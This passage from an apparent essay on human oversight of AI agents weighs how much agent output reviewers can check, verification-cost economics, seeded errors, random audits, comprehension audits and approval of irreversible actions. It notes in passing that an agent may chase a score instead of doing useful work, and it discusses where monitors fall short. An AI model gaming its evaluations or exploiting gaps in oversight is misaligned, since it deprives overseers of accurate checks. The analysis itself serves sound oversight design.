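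The assumption about time clearly fails if supervision means reading everything. Anthropic's workforce study estimated that reading a week of output from one engineer's or researcher's agents would take 424 hours, so someone who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it.

Some of the staff who are supposed to do the supervising openly say they have stopped looking at the details. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks "at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are only individual remarks.

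It is unclear how often these supervisors would recognise an error. Both companies publish figures on how often people intervene in their agents' work, but a researcher may intervene only after a program has crashed. Neither company measures publicly how well staff understand what the agents produce. The claim of human supervision may therefore be true of the goals and the final approval, but readers can infer little from it about the work in between.

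Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use got a human review, much as before. But reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

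Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as they used to, spread over almost three times as much code, as one would expect if their capacity were fixed. But the calculation is rough because it combines different averages, and reviewers might comment less on a given amount of code because the code has improved or because they discuss it elsewhere. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' internal ones.

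### Verification as the scarce resource

In February 2026, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu extended this kind of argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, people's capacity to verify that work will become the main limit on growth.

Their model has two costs for each task. The cost to automate it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify it depends on people:

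cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, which can be milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. A firm automates a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It checks the result only if verification fits its budget, which gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
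|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power lets AI do more tasks, but it doesn't make those tasks easier for people to verify. The runaway risk zone, which contains the tasks that AI can do but people can't readily verify, therefore grows. Firms still have a reason to use AI for these tasks, because they get the benefits while other people bear part of the losses.

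Catalini and colleagues think verification could even get more expensive. People learn to check work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks on which juniors learn. In a simple version of the model, the long-run stock of experience is:

experience = (routine work + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody adds practice, people's experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Whenever experts correct an AI, they also produce training data that helps automate more of their field. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will have to ration expert attention and check samples rather than everything.

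#### Does verification have to stay scarce?

The scarcity is partly built into the equations. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify, so the gap between the two costs can only widen unless people gain experience, get faster feedback or spend more. This result depends on the assumption that verification doesn't get cheaper as AI improves, which the model doesn't test.

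The formula also multiplies the wage by the whole feedback time. If an expert reviews an investment plan in two hours and its outcome is known five years later, the formula counts five years of her wages. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that she remains responsible until then. Counting the whole period makes sense for insurance, but it greatly overstates how long she spends on the review.

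Checks can also become faster. Catalini and colleagues accept this for what they call easy verification, such as confirming a mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it. But a modest improvement isn't enough for the team with 4,000 outputs. If each check took three minutes instead of 12, the team would catch 14.4 errors a week and miss 105.6. To check everything in 40 hours, it could spend only 36 seconds on each output.

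Software can also do part of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this. If software can do a share m of the checking and people have time for a share h of the rest, the total share checked is:

m + (1 − m) · h

If software did 80% of each check and left 2.4 minutes of work for a person, the team could complete the human part for 1,000 of the 4,000 outputs. The share of checking work done would rise from 5% to 85% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). The remaining 15% would all need human judgment, so the share of errors caught could be lower than 85%.

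Automated review is probably the strongest objection. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI it checks and creates false confidence. This is a problem, but a flawed AI reviewer can still be far better than a person who sees 5% of the work. Suppose it catches only 39% of errors, as in the earlier example with highly correlated mistakes, and so flags 47 of the 120. If a third of its flags were real errors, the team would have about 140 flags to examine, which would take 28 hours. Even if people recognised only 60% of the real errors, they would correct 28 a week instead of 3.6.

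*Flow-by-Flow* replies that someone must also verify the automated reviewer, and that this chain must end with a person whose capacity is limited. But people don't have to check every decision, because a small team can measure the quality of a very large stream of work from a random sample. The team can't correct most of the errors, but it can find out whether the system is good enough to keep using.

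Finally, liability can make firms spend more on checking by making them pay for the harm their AI causes others. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, quotes Catalini's prediction that companies which understand these risks and can insure them "will be the ones that profit". But insurers would need reliable error rates to set a price, and a firm can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Liability also doesn't increase the number of experts who can do the checking, so at first it may mostly raise their wages.

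It isn't certain that firms check too little. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to discourage an AI agent from chasing a score instead of doing useful work. If the amount of AI is fixed and no risk is shared across firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would benefit society. But society would also benefit if firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The model therefore supports using somewhat less AI and checking it better, rather than adding checks to everything.

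### Designing for limited attention

An organisation can ask its reviewers to make fewer decisions, with more time and better evidence for each. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times and the user spends ten seconds on each request. That takes 33 minutes, and the user could instead spend 11 minutes each on the plan, the riskiest action and the finished work. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions. But in Yan's experiment, people who got fewer prompts blocked fewer bad actions, so removing prompts isn't enough.

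The evidence also has to be easy to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where every agent output arrives as a list of exact changes in a fixed format, so a reviewer can see what would change without comparing two versions. Setting this up takes some engineering work, but it saves time on every review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly recommends automating low-risk checks so that people have time for the high-risk ones.

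#### Seeded errors and random audits

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests occasionally planting errors in AI outputs and sharing the detection rates anonymously with the whole team. He also recommends analysing the errors reviewers missed, rotating reviewers, and bringing in outsiders who are less used to the system. The article doesn't report a trial of any of these measures.

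Seeding errors takes fairly little time. If the team includes four seeded errors among its 200 checks each week, it uses 2% of its review time, plus the time to write them. After 13 weeks, it has results for 52. If the reviewers caught 31, their detection rate is probably between 45% and 73%. That range is too wide to rank individual reviewers, but it is enough to show that the team doesn't catch 90% of such errors. Someone also has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before a client sees them.

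Seeding errors may also help reviewers stay alert. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI gets more accurate. An employer could reward reviewers for catching seeded errors, which can turn up regularly even if real ones are rare. But reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded ones, especially if the same colleague writes them all.

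Random audits measure the error rate of the AI's work. If the team reserves 50 of its 200 weekly checks for randomly chosen outputs, those checks take ten hours a week and total 650 in a quarter. If 3% of outputs contain errors and a check detects 60% of them, the team should find about 12 errors. At a 10% error rate it should find 39, so it would easily notice the difference. It couldn't reliably distinguish 3% from 2%, because at 2% it should find about eight.

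The team should set this checking budget in advance, because random checks seem the easiest to drop before a deadline. It could then tell clients or regulators how many outputs it produced, how many it checked, how it chose which to check, and what share of seeded errors it caught. This would be much more informative than saying that a human is "in the loop".

#### Limits on irreversible actions

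Limits on what an agent can do are useful even if nobody notices its mistakes in time. On the website described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the agent can't write to the live database or publish a page, so its mistakes stay in a draft until a person accepts it.

Such limits may require few approvals. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's large sample appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 4,000 actions would include 32 irreversible ones, and reviewing each for 12 minutes would take a person under seven hours. An agent whose job is to send emails or make payments would need many more approvals, and the limits would make it much less useful.

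A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody reverses it in time. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct, but correcting it doesn't undo a loan that a bank has already used it to approve. Organisations therefore need to combine these limits with some way of finding errors before people rely on the work.

#### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check whether the people responsible for AI-led research understand it. Independent experts choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them in a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. The people being questioned can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.

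The researchers must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and they must know the results well. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions about it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. If they don't meet this standard, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the problem is fixed. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

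Because the auditors take a sample, the company doesn't need someone to examine every output. The table in the proposal shows how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

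If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. On average they find about four failures, not 99% of them, because the rest of the work goes unaudited. A company where one piece of work in ten would fail has a 17% chance of passing all 17 audits.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, 17 audits would have a 94% chance of finding at least one, and it would take 29 audits to reach 99%. Well-prepared researchers might hide gaps in their understanding, which is why the proposal includes short notice and follow-up questions.

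The meetings for 17 audits would take only about 25 hours, but preparing for them would take much longer. The auditors need expertise comparable to the researchers' and extended access to the company's confidential work. Few organisations can supply such auditors, and those that can may depend on the company's goodwill.

No AI company has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade or how much the audits would slow research. Researchers who understand an experiment well enough to explain it can also still miss a bug in its code. Even so, the audits would test a claim that current figures on approvals and interventions can't settle, and a pilot without penalties would be a reasonable start.

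### Should a person approve each step?

There is a good case for having a human approve every step when mistakes are disastrous. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents some harm, and a chance to save a live database is worth ten seconds of reading. Approval also makes a named person responsible. Without it, responsibility may be spread across so many people that nobody feels obliged to stop a doubtful project. People also do much better than 13.6% in some settings, as in Yan's experiment.

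Human approval may also be worth requiring as a precaution against problems nobody yet knows how to test for. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI shouldn't improve itself without human oversight until developers have strong evidence that it is safe. They note that even some groups pursuing fully automated AI research admit its safety is an unsolved problem.

Without believing that AI is safe, opponents of step-by-step approval can argue that hundreds of approvals use up the attention a person needs for the few decisions that matter, and that an automated reviewer catches more of the dangerous actions. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank in that position would do better to have a person prepare the documents.

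Approval can also be unfair to the person who gives it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which someone takes the blame for a system she can't really control. If an employer gives a reviewer 4,000 outputs and time to check only 200, her signature on the other 3,800 protects the employer more than the public.

Requiring approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for a person to judge from the evidence in front of her. For long runs of routine, reversible actions, the case against requiring approval is stronger, provided that the time saved goes into checking plans and results. An organisation can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same hours and the same planted errors, and comparing how many serious errors each group misses. One group would approve every step, and the other would review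 only the plan, the irreversible actions and the finished work.
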